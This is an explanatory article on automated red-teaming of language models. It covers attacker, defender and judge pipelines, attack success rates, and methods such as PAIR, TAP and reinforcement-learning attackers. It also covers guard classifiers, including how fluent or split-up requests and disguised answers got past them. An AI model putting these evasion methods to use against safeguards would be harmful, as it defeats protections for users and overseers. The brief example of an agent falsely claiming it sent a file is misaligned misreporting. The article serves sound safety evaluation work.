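# Automated red-teaming pipelines: attacker, defender and judge, and attack success rates by category

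## The three roles and one complete run

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone hostile does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the military to cybersecurity and then to artificial intelligence. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the AI version as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats red-teaming as one phase in a broader search for failures. *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software-security foundation OWASP, divides the exercise itself into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance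 to reporting and repair.

Human testers are expensive. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes the company's own attacking model, argues for automation on the usual grounds that human exercises take a long time to design and run and cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a robust model. The basic design goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one model wrote test inputs, a second model answered them, and a classifier picked out the harmful answers.

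The *attacker* is a model or program that receives a *goal*, meaning one thing it should try to obtain, and usually some description of the system it faces. It returns an *attempt*, which may be one prompt or a whole conversation. The *defender* receives the attempt and returns a response. It consists of the *target*, which is the model under attack, and the safeguards around it. The target runs with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The *judge* reads the exchange and returns a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded. The judge is usually a single classifier, though *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) also allows a jury of several models, with a measure of how far they agree.

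The target's settings, such as its system prompt, are easy to overlook. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the target's response as a function of both the prompt and the configuration. The same model may well behave differently under another system prompt, so a result that names only the model leaves out part of what the testers attacked.

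### One attempt, from goal to log entry

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform that can test any attacker against any set of safeguards around a shared target. The components exchange messages in a fixed format, so one can follow an attempt from each component to the next.

A *category* is a group of goals that involve the same kind of harm. Suppose the category is privacy, and the goal is to make a bank's chatbot reveal a certain account number. The operators have planted this fake number, along with other invented secrets, in the documents the chatbot can search. The attacker receives a description of the chatbot, the conversation so far and hints drawn from earlier rounds. It returns a prompt, a label for the type of attack and a confidence score.

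The prompt goes first to a guard, which returns "block" or "allow" with a reason and may also substitute a cleaned-up version of the prompt. The target then answers the prompt it receives, producing the raw response. Another guard may edit this before delivery. The result is the delivered response, the only text a user would see. If the first guard blocks the prompt, the target still answers the original version, and the platform scores that answer without delivering it, so testers learn how potent the blocked attack was. Shen and colleagues concede that this measurement is counterfactual and may overstate the risk in a deployed system.

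Suppose the guard allows the prompt and the chatbot reveals the account number. The judge receives the prompt, the guard's decision and both versions of the response. Because the number is on the list of planted secrets, the judge marks the attempt a success by text match. If the chatbot had instead revealed a secret the attacker wasn't after, the verdict would have been "partial", because the leak is real but doesn't show that the attacker can reach its goal. The platform added this verdict after a scoring error. An earlier version stored the outcome as two yes-or-no values and credited mixed rounds to whichever counter registered them first, and the scores in one 30-round contest added up to 27.

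The last step is to write the log entry, which should hold the category, the goal, the prompt, the guard's decision, the raw and delivered responses, and the verdict with the evidence for it. Shen and colleagues also record whether the round ended with a block at the input, a change to the reply before delivery, a refusal by the target on its own, or a successful attack. *Reporting*, part of the manual for the open-source language model scanner garak, describes a simpler format. Each attempt has an identifier and a status, which shows whether the attempt is unsent, answered but not evaluated, or answered and evaluated.

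Information missing from a log is hard to recover later. The ACEA platform did not record which model served as the target in its experiments. Shen and colleagues had to infer the four target models by matching run times against another server's request log, and for two of them the inference rests on a single run. They could not identify the judge's model. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to reanalyze other people's work, but the existing logs were too coarse, so they ran new experiments.

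### One pass or a loop

In the simplest pipeline, no step sends its results back to an earlier one. The overall evaluation in *HarmBench* (2024), a standard benchmark for attacks and refusals, works this way. An attack method produces test cases for each goal, the target completes them, and a classifier scores the completions. The three steps can be run at separate times.

A loop uses the outcome of one attempt to write the next. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. For a goal *q*, the attacker submits attempt *x*ₖ. Running it produces a record *τ*ₖ of the target's responses, its tool use and the resulting state of its environment. The judge *J* returns a verdict *y*ₖ = *J*(*q*, *τ*ₖ), which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the attempt fails, a critic uses the record to write a diagnosis *c*ₖ of what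 went wrong, and the attacker uses *x*ₖ, *c*ₖ and the history of earlier attempts to write *x*ₖ₊₁. The testers reset the environment to its starting state before each new attempt. The loop stops when an attempt succeeds or when it reaches the limit of *K* attempts.

This is closer to how a determined person would behave, but it also changes what the counts mean. A loop that stops at the first success records at most one success per goal. It makes few attempts on easy goals and uses its whole attempt budget on hard ones, so the number of attempts in a category depends on how the attacks went. Feedback also leads the attacker to search for whatever gets a high score, including responses that the scorer rates highly by mistake.

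For that reason, some studies separate the score that guides the search from the verdict reported in the results. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with several methods, some of them loops. During the attack, a fast scorer rated each response, and the attacker used the rating to choose its next step and decide when to stop. Afterwards, a panel of five models from five vendors reread every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them found it harmful. A later round of the study changed the scorer for one method but kept the same panel, so the change could affect which prompts the search reached but not the final standard. Because the panel reread only apparent successes, it could not correct cases where the fast scorer had missed a harmful response, and these remained failures in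 the results.

### The guard classifier and the judge

A pipeline usually contains at least two classifiers that label text harmful or harmless, and they are easy to confuse. The *guard classifier* is part of the defender and blocks inputs or outputs during the exchange. The judge is separate from the defender and scores the exchange after it ends.

*SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a guard, formally separates it from the judge. The guard gives each incoming query a safety score before the target produces anything. A separate external judge reads the response of the whole system, guard included, and an attack counts as successful only if that judge labels it successful. Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming framework, lists two questions a scorer might answer: "Was this prompt blocked?" and "Was our objective achieved?" A prompt that isn't blocked may still fail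 to achieve the objective, because the target itself may refuse.

The two classifiers' mistakes also have different effects. A guard that wrongly flags harmless text denies a legitimate user an answer, and one that misses an attack may let harm through. When a judge wrongly flags harmless text, no user is refused, but the defender looks weaker than it is. Missed attacks make the defender look safer than it is.

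So one classifier should not both filter responses and judge them. If the same model did both with the same threshold, it would judge every response it had let through to be harmless, and the run would show no successful attacks however harmful the responses were.

### Two senses of leakage

*Leakage* means that protected information or prohibited content appears in the defender's response. The two call for different kinds of evidence.

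Testers plant secrets before the attack so that they can compare the target's response with the originals. A chatbot under pressure may invent an account number, and a judge that sees only the reply cannot tell whether the number is real. Testers can find out by checking it against the list of planted numbers. *HarmBench* similarly tests for copyrighted text directly, using hashes (short fingerprints of text). Perez and colleagues give the example of a looser check, a program that looks for a social security number. It can establish that the output has the right format, but not that the number belongs to anybody. Exact matching also has a limitation, because it misses a secret that the target paraphrases or reveals in pieces.

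When the goal is prohibited content, such as help with fraud, a judge must decide whether each response qualifies, because there is no original to compare it with and no complete list of responses that would help. For such goals, *HarmBench* uses a language model that its developers trained further for the task. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion of success, which can be pictured as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Testers care about the criterion, but they record the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. The figures for privacy and fraud in the same table may therefore rest on evidence of quite different strength, since responses can often be checked against an original for privacy goals but seldom for fraud goals.

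Attacks are harder to judge when the target system can act as well as talk. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, points out that a compliant-sounding reply does not prove the action took place, and that an action may have real effects the reply does not show. An agent might say it has sent a file when the transfer failed, or send the file and not mention it. The judge in the benchmark that Kang and colleagues use therefore inspects the state of the simulated environment after the attempt, and does not count unsafe words alone as a success.

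### Finding failures and estimating a rate

A team may run a pipeline to collect examples of failures or to estimate how often they happen. The same log can serve both aims, which is probably why people treat them as one.

When the aim is to find failures, one confirmed example is enough to show that the defender can fail in that way. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof". The attacker can repeat whatever worked last time and abandon goals that lead nowhere. A person can read the responses the judge flagged and discard the false alarms. Perez and colleagues offered their method for this purpose, as a way to uncover many failures, without promising to find them all.

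An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. People use it to draw conclusions about attempts that nobody made and goals that nobody listed. To give the rate a definite meaning, Chouldechova and colleagues want a study to specify what counts as success, what population the goals come from, and under what conditions the attacker works, including its resources and its knowledge of the target. Choices that help testers search for successful attacks can distort the rate. For example, if testers favour goals on which earlier attacks worked, the rate partly reflects that selection. The judge's false alarms raise the count of successes and its misses lower it, so somebody also has to check a sample of the responses it passed as harmless. Testers need to log failed attempts as carefully as successful ones, because the denominator includes both.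 The garak scanner writes a separate log of only the successes, which is useful to an engineer repairing faults but is not enough by itself to calculate a rate.

In a hypothetical run, a team attacks one defender with 200 goals in three categories and makes five attempts at every goal, with no early stopping.

| Category | Goals | Attempts | Successful attempts | Goals with at least one success |
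|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Privacy | 10 | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Fraud | 40 | 200 | 20 | 12 |
| Cybersecurity | 150 | 750 | 15 | 12 |

The attacker's ten privacy successes were on three goals, with five on one, three on another and two on the third. The defender resisted every attempt at the other seven privacy goals. Across the three categories, the judge counted 45 successes in 1,000 attempts, and an engineer could start reading those 45 exchanges immediately. How often this defender leaks depends on whether we count attempts or goals.

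## How attempts are generated, and what experiments on attackers found

The counts in that table also depend on which attacker wrote the attempts. A weaker attacker would probably have had fewer than 45 successes in 1,000 attempts, and the defender would have looked safer even though it hadn't changed. When Perez and colleagues tested four versions of an attacker on the same chatbot in 2022, the share of offensive replies ranged from under 4% to over 40%.

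### Four ways to write a question

The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, with a hand-written prompt that made it act as a conversation partner. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. It wrote questions that could start a conversation, and the chatbot answered each one. A classifier then estimated the probability *r* that the answer was offensive. This classifier was a smaller version of Gopher trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

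The four versions differed in how they generated questions. In *zero-shot generation*, the attacker continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The prompt contained no request for provocative questions. Repeated random sampling produced 500,000 different questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

For *few-shot generation*, the researchers put five of the earlier questions into the prompt as examples, drawing them at random with weights proportional to e^(10*r*). A question whose answer scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose answer scored 0.1. The new questions provoked offensive answers more often than the earlier ones and were about as varied. For *supervised learning*, the researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded. They made only one pass through this data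 to preserve variety, but the resulting questions were still less varied than the few-shot ones and no more effective.

*Reinforcement learning* goes furthest. The attacker writes a question, the chatbot answers, and training shifts the attacker towards questions that earn a higher reward. The reward here was −log(1 − *r*), which grows without limit as the classifier approaches certainty, and a text without a question mark earned −3. An attacker trained this way can end up repeating the one question that pays best. To prevent that, the researchers added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's next-word probabilities have moved from those it started with. Training minimised a weighted sum:

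loss = *α* × (KL penalty) + (1 − *α*) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

A larger *α* keeps the attacker closer to its starting point. At *α* = 0.4, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries. At *α* = 0.3, more than 40% of the answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

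Most of the failures behind a 40% rate may come from a single weakness, so a chatbot with that rate does not necessarily have ten times as many faults as one with a rate of 4%. Fixing that weakness could remove most of the measured failures but leave every fault that the attacker had stopped looking for. The zero-shot failures were far less frequent but probably more useful to an engineer, because they covered a wider range of faults. When no question succeeds, Perez and colleagues treat this as evidence of low risk only for the distribution of questions that the attacker produced.

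The researchers also used the same half-million questions to test whether the chatbot leaked training data. They replaced the classifier with a text comparison, and counted a leak whenever 13 consecutive words of an answer matched a training document. This happened in 1,709 answers, about 0.3% of the total. In 821 of them the matching passage occurred only once in the training data, so a model can reproduce text that isn't repeated there. Some matches weren't breaches of privacy, including 106 cases where the question had asked for a quotation and the chatbot supplied one.

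Another set of questions asked for social security numbers, and 1,006 answers contained a number in the right format. These answers included 825 different numbers, of which 32 appeared in the training data, and 31 of those looked fake. The format check mentioned earlier would have counted all 1,006 answers as leaks, although they contained at most one real number from the training data.

### Success against variety

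Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, adapted from a score for comparing translations, to measure how much an attacker repeats itself. For each question, they calculated how many word sequences it shares with each of 1,000 others and kept the highest overlap. A low average across the questions means a varied set, but Self-BLEU can miss repetition when two questions make the same request in different words.

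Newer studies tend to measure how varied the attempts are by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and averaging the similarity over pairs of attempts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. Testers would like to count separate weaknesses, and distance between texts is only a stand-in for that, because two prompts can look quite different and work for the same reason.

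Reinforcement learning that rewards only success seems to narrow an attacker's range of attacks fairly reliably. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) conjectures that this happens because the attacker has no incentive to try anything new once an attack works, and because a stronger KL penalty doesn't help much when the reference model is itself a poor attacker. To counter this, it adds a bonus for randomness and a reward for novelty. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several training methods. Plain reinforcement learning reached nearly 100% success with almost no diversity, while the paper's own multi-step method had somewhat lower success but considerably more diversity. The curiosity method averaged 69% success, with a spread of 42 percentage points either way because its success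 rate started high and then fell.

Loss of diversity is still a problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker in three runs, rewarding only success and updating the defender as well. He measured how varied the attacks were on each of 26 goals, before and after training. The trained attackers retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the original variety. Tava had set 0.75 as the threshold for reduced diversity, and all three runs met this criterion at round 12, though not at the earlier checks. The success rate kept rising throughout, so a plot of success alone would have shown steady improvement.

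It is less clear whether training the defender alongside the attacker helps. In a follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender delayed the loss of attack diversity, but the difference had disappeared by iteration 24. The paper also cites a self-play method whose developers report that joint training produced diverse attacks, and another study that found the opposite.

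Rewarding an attacker for variety can lower its success rate, though perhaps by less than the trade-off suggests. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, such a reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of goal the attacker had trained on and raised it on other kinds. One would expect this if the attacker had learned several approaches instead of one. For some settings, however, the extra reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

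### Refining one prompt, or searching a tree

An attacker can also improve during an attack, without any change to its weights. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, and "black box" means the attacker sees only the target's responses. PAIR is a loop like the one described earlier, except that the attacker, rather than a separate critic, assesses how each new prompt improves on the last. The target has no memory of previous attempts.

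Chao and colleagues treat this as a search and ask how best to use a limited number of queries. They run *N* chains in parallel, each with at most *K* refinements, for a maximum of *N* × *K* queries per goal. Most successes came at the first or second step of a chain, and in very long chains the attacker got stuck repeating itself. They therefore chose 30 chains of at most three steps, or up to 90 queries. A goal counts as a success if any of those queries works, so allowing more queries raises the success rate.

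Chao and colleagues then changed the attacker and kept the target, the 100 goals and the budget the same. With Vicuna, an open model, as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. GPT-3.5 did worst despite being the largest of the three. They suspect that its safety training interfered and that it followed the required output format less well. A later study, ADVERSA, found that ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write attacks. If the attacker keeps refusing, the pipeline will report a low success rate even though the target never faced a proper attempt, so the log has to record those refusals.

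PAIR follows each chain separately. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the chains into a tree and called the method TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). One round works as follows:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in play.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted off the goal, before they cost a query.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
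4. If nothing succeeded, the ten prompts with the highest scores go on to the next round, for at most ten rounds.

This method is the same as PAIR if it uses one variation per prompt and no pruning. Mehrotra and colleagues tested what the extra variations and the pruning each contributed by removing them in turn and attacking GPT-4 Turbo with 50 goals.

| Version | Goals achieved | Average queries |
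|---|---:|---:|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the success. Discarding off-topic prompts mainly saves queries, but it also raises the success rate somewhat, probably because those prompts can otherwise crowd useful ones out of the ten places.

TAP beat PAIR on most targets, usually with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP achieved 60% of the goals and PAIR 24%, but TAP used more queries, an average of 116 to PAIR's 55, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better search from the effect of more queries. GPT-4 also both guided the search as evaluator and judged the final results. This could produce the false successes discussed earlier, although Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled responses by hand and report a similar pattern.

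With Vicuna as both attacker and target, Chao and colleagues report a 78% success rate for PAIR, while Mehrotra and colleagues report 94%. The two papers used different goals and judges, and either difference could account for the gap. PAIR therefore has no single established success rate against Vicuna, even when the attacker model is specified.

In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, TAP succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and PAIR succeeded on none. It was reasonable at the time to call the model robust.

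### Programs that redesign the attacker

People designed how PAIR and TAP handle branching, scoring and memory. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) automates that design work too, using GPT-5 as a "meta agent" that writes whole attack programs. Each program directs a smaller model that writes the prompts, and can query the target and the judge as it runs.

The search imitates natural selection. It starts with an archive of two human-designed attacks and their success rates. In each generation, the meta agent reads the archive and writes three new programs. Each program is tested on 16 goals, and the one with the highest success rate is tested on 50 goals and then added to the archive. A shared memory of failed and successful prompts carries over between generations. Yuan and colleagues ran the search for ten generations against each of three small open models, using goals from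 HarmBench. The best programs had success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B.

Llama-2-7B, which had seemed robust in 2023, was now failing almost every test, although its weights had not changed. The earlier 4% measured what TAP could do in a limited number of queries on a different set of goals, so it was much weaker evidence of the model's robustness than it appeared.

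The search still depended heavily on human designs. When the researchers removed the better of the two human designs from the archive, the search stopped improving after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5 as the meta agent, it never matched the original result. The programs also became more alike, with one family of prompt templates and the same method of recombining earlier prompts appearing in all ten generations against Llama-2-7B. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the meta agent's training on published red-teaming research, which would make the system better at combining known ideas than at finding new ones. However, a variant that selected programs for the novelty of their successful prompts continued to find new kinds of prompts.

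Success rates near 100% also hide differences that matter to testers. On a test of 50 goals, the steps from 96% to 98% to 100% are one goal each, which is smaller than the judge's error. When five people reviewed 200 of the responses, the majority rejected about 13 of the 151 that the judge had counted as successes. On StrongREJECT, a judge that grades the quality of harmful answers, the programs scored 0.58 against Llama-2-7B, 0.59 against Llama-3-8B and 0.85 against Qwen3-8B. The answers from Qwen3-8B were therefore markedly more useful to an attacker, a difference that barely shows in the success rates.

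A partial repair also doesn't show up in a saturated success rate. If developers fix half of a model's weaknesses and the attacker exploits the other half, the rate stays at 100%. The number of queries per success is more informative once the rate has saturated, and it kept falling over successive generations after the success rate had levelled off.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Comparing three attackers on one target, as PAIR did, can't show whether there is a general rule. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals would not obscure differences in skill. They then ran four attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on every pair, using 50 HarmBench goals and up to 25 attempts per goal.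 A judge that took no part in the search scored every response afterwards. The analysis uses the most successful method for each pair.

As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination across many subjects. Better models made better attackers, and the relation was close to a straight line. They also made harder targets. What mattered for a given pair was the gap between the two scores, which Panfilov and colleagues define on the logit scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This transformation stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that a step from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. For attacker score *a* and target score *t*, the gap and the fitted curve are

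*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

logit(success rate) = *kδ* + *b*

The researchers fitted *k* and *b* separately for each target. The median curve has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 0.62, about the level of the strongest one in the study, it gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Gap *δ* | Predicted share of goals achieved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
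| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |

An evenly matched attacker thus achieves about a third of its goals, and the rate falls steeply once the target is stronger than the attacker. A version of the curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family predicted rates close to those observed for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI.

Four targets, Llama-2 in three sizes and the early Llama-3-8B, resisted far better than their examination scores would predict, and the researchers left them out of the median. They suggest that heavy safety training explains this, including a tendency in Llama-2 to refuse even harmless requests. Examination scores don't measure how much effort a developer spent on safety. But AgenticRed achieved almost every goal against two of these models, so part of their apparent strength was probably specific to the four methods in the study.

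AgenticRed also casts doubt on the rule itself. The models writing prompts inside its programs were Mixtral and Qwen3-8B, both far weaker than the newest commercial systems. Based on the median curve, they should mostly have failed. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless report attack success rates of 100% against GPT-5.1 and 88% against GPT-5.2, using programs that the search had developed on small open models. One explanation is that GPT-5 wrote the programs, so much of the relevant ability came from their design rather than from the models writing the prompts. Panfilov and colleagues had already found that stronger attack methods shift the curve and let an attacker succeed across a wider capability gap. They also warned that their framework might not apply to a weak model specially trained as an attacker.

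The same caution applies to their forecast for human testers, which represents a person by an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and predicts that human attacks will become steadily less effective as models improve. People reuse tricks that worked on earlier goals, but the attackers in this experiment started each goal afresh. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that a more direct test of persuasion, if one is available, would be a better measure than general ability.

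Another of their experiments kept the attacker in PAIR fixed and changed the judge that gives it feedback. A more capable judge raised the success rate when only the prompt it ranked highest counted, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted. The better judge was picking out good prompts that the attacker would have written anyway. Testers might therefore disagree about how much the judge matters, depending on whether they have one attempt per goal or 25.

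### The same attacker, run again

All these comparisons assume that an attacker would do about as well if run again. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, tested that assumption for breaking into computers, a different task from jailbreaking. Four models each made 100 attempts to compromise a server with three deliberate weaknesses, with the same instructions and controlling program throughout. Earlier studies in this area typically ran each model one to ten times, according to a survey Erdem cites.

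Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three weaknesses in 85 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25. If the runs are independent, a tester who tried qwen2.5-coder three times would have a 42% chance of never seeing it exploit all three, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. Another tester, after one lucky run, might report that the same model can take over the whole server.

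The models also differed in how they attacked and how they failed. GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences over 100 runs, and Gemini in 48. In 52 runs qwen2.5-coder declared the job finished too early, while GPT-4o-mini more often ran out of steps. A higher step limit might help GPT-4o-mini but would do little for qwen2.5-coder, so changing the limit could change the ranking.

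Claude's 61% is of little use for comparing it with the other three models, because it reflects server failures as well as the model's ability. In 39 of its runs, on two days in March, the attack broke off because the provider's servers were overloaded. Erdem first recorded these errors as safety refusals, and corrected this only after going back through the full logs. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.3, because the program never set the value for Anthropic's models.

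An attack success rate depends on the attacker and the number of attempts allowed, as well as on the target. Repeated runs can average out chance, but they don't remove this dependence. Even the ranking of targets can depend on the attacker. In results that Yuan and colleagues took from another study for comparison, PAIR succeeded on 72.5% of goals against GPT-5.1 and 3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a method called ActorAttack succeeded on 31% against GPT-5.1 and 66.5% against Claude.

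## What the defender consists of, and what experiments on it found

Five parts of the defender may prevent an attacker's prompt from producing a harmful reply: the target model's trained refusals, its system prompt, its sampling settings, guard classifiers, and monitoring of the attacker's account.

### What each part contributes

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured several of these parts one at a time. They attacked two open models using the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and a genetic search, which builds new prompts from the best earlier ones. They ran the search against each model alone and then with each of seven safeguards, adapting it to the safeguard it faced.

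*Trained refusal* is a model's tendency, acquired in safety training, to decline harmful requests. Without added safeguards, the search succeeded on about 74 of the 100 goals against Vicuna and about 15 against Llama-2-7B, which had more safety training. Developers can strengthen trained refusal by training a model against an automated attacker, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

A *system prompt* that encourages refusal is easy to add. On Vicuna it lowered the success rate of plainly worded requests from 7% to 3%, but it made almost no difference against the genetic search, which succeeded 75% of the time with the prompt and 74% without it.

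*Sampling settings* affect whether a result can be repeated. Testers often make the model choose the most probable next token every time, hoping to get identical answers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts this way, 6.3% of the responses still changed. This can happen when two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, because the way the hardware groups prompts together can change which token ranks higher.

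*Guard classifiers* may read the prompt, the response or the target's internal activations, and how well they work depends heavily on the attack. A filter that flags text a language model finds improbable blocked every prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. A probe on Vicuna's activations blocked 89% of plain requests and none of the fluent prompts. Only a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters worked against all three kinds of prompt, and it cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%. But when the attacker was a model that rewrites its own prompts, 19% of the attacks got past the same guard, with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

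*Account-level monitoring* differs from the other parts because one attempt can affect the next. OpenAI's *safety checks* describes how the company can block an individual user from its models after a clear violation of its rules on biology and chemistry. After repeated violations, the whole organisation can lose access. For cybersecurity, OpenAI may suspend access temporarily once suspicious traffic passes a threshold, and later requests return an error.

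This can distort a success rate badly. Suppose a team plans 1,000 attempts, and 45 of the first 300 succeed before the provider suspends the account. The success rate is 15% over the attempts that reached the model, but 4.5% if the team counts the other 700 error messages as failed attacks. The lower figure might describe an attacker with only one account, but it is a poor measure of how the model would have answered.

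### What a test through an API includes

Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests. Trained refusal is always present, but other safeguards depend on the provider and settings. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default, but its protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, always apply.

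Newer Claude models come with guard classifiers on the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response rather than an error. One field marks the response as a refusal, and usually another names the policy area. If the block comes before the model has written anything, the text is empty. A pipeline that checks only the text could record this as a technical fault and drop the attempt from the denominator of the attack success rate.

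The same request may turn out differently in the Claude app, which by default passes many blocked requests to a less capable Opus model that may answer them, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. API customers have to turn this on. If they do, later turns of the conversation can go straight to Opus for about an hour, without a new refusal to mark the change. An attack that succeeds at that point has succeeded against Opus, so the log needs to record which model answered. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. According to its *Cyber Safety*, some GPT-5.3-Codex requests may go to the older GPT-5.2.

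A model's guards can also change when its name doesn't. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in August 2026 on its own services first, with other cloud platforms to follow, so for a time the model's guards depended on where people used it. Anyone reporting a success rate therefore has to give the date and platform as well as the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, active guards and any fallback. They should also mention any accounts that providers suspended during the test.

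A full description of a defender doesn't show how much each part contributes to its refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) placed a text-only guard in front of two open models and counted the guard's blocks separately from the models' own refusals. The count is exact because the guard always returns the same message. Against disguised requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts in 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced 41–45% of all refusals. Its share fell to 0% when the request was in an image, because the guard could not read images.

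The guard's share rose to 99% when the researchers showed it the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guard would have. Evaluation code can make the same substitution by accident if it keeps only one copy of the request for every component to read. The guard appeared to lower the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points when it read the plain request, compared with 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had sent.

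### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in January by researchers at Anthropic, is the most detailed public account of a commercial guard. The guard is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its name comes from a "constitution", written rules for what the model may and may not help with. Developers use these rules to generate artificial examples, then train the classifiers on those examples.

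The first generation had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic reports that the two classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs. In further testing, some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that got past the prompt classifier. Others got the model to disguise its answer in a way that the response classifier could not detect without seeing the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack, but only to 49% under another, so a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

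The researchers addressed this with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the response, together with the prompt, as the model writes it. This needed no special training, because the existing input classifier already worked well when it could read both the prompt and the response. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the total cost of running the guards rose by half.

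To reduce compute, the researchers split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. A flag at the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In an early version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The first stage of that version was a small language model, which still had to process every exchange and accounted for 77% of the remaining compute.

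The final version replaces that small model with a linear probe, which computes a harm score as a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations, using learned weights. The protected model already computes these activations as it writes, so the probe requires almost no extra computation. Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. In training, they also gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, so that there was little penalty for a low score on a harmless opening.

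About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also says that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's result gives some reason to doubt this, since their attacks got past a probe completely. However, that probe was simpler, ran on a much smaller model, and had no second stage behind it.

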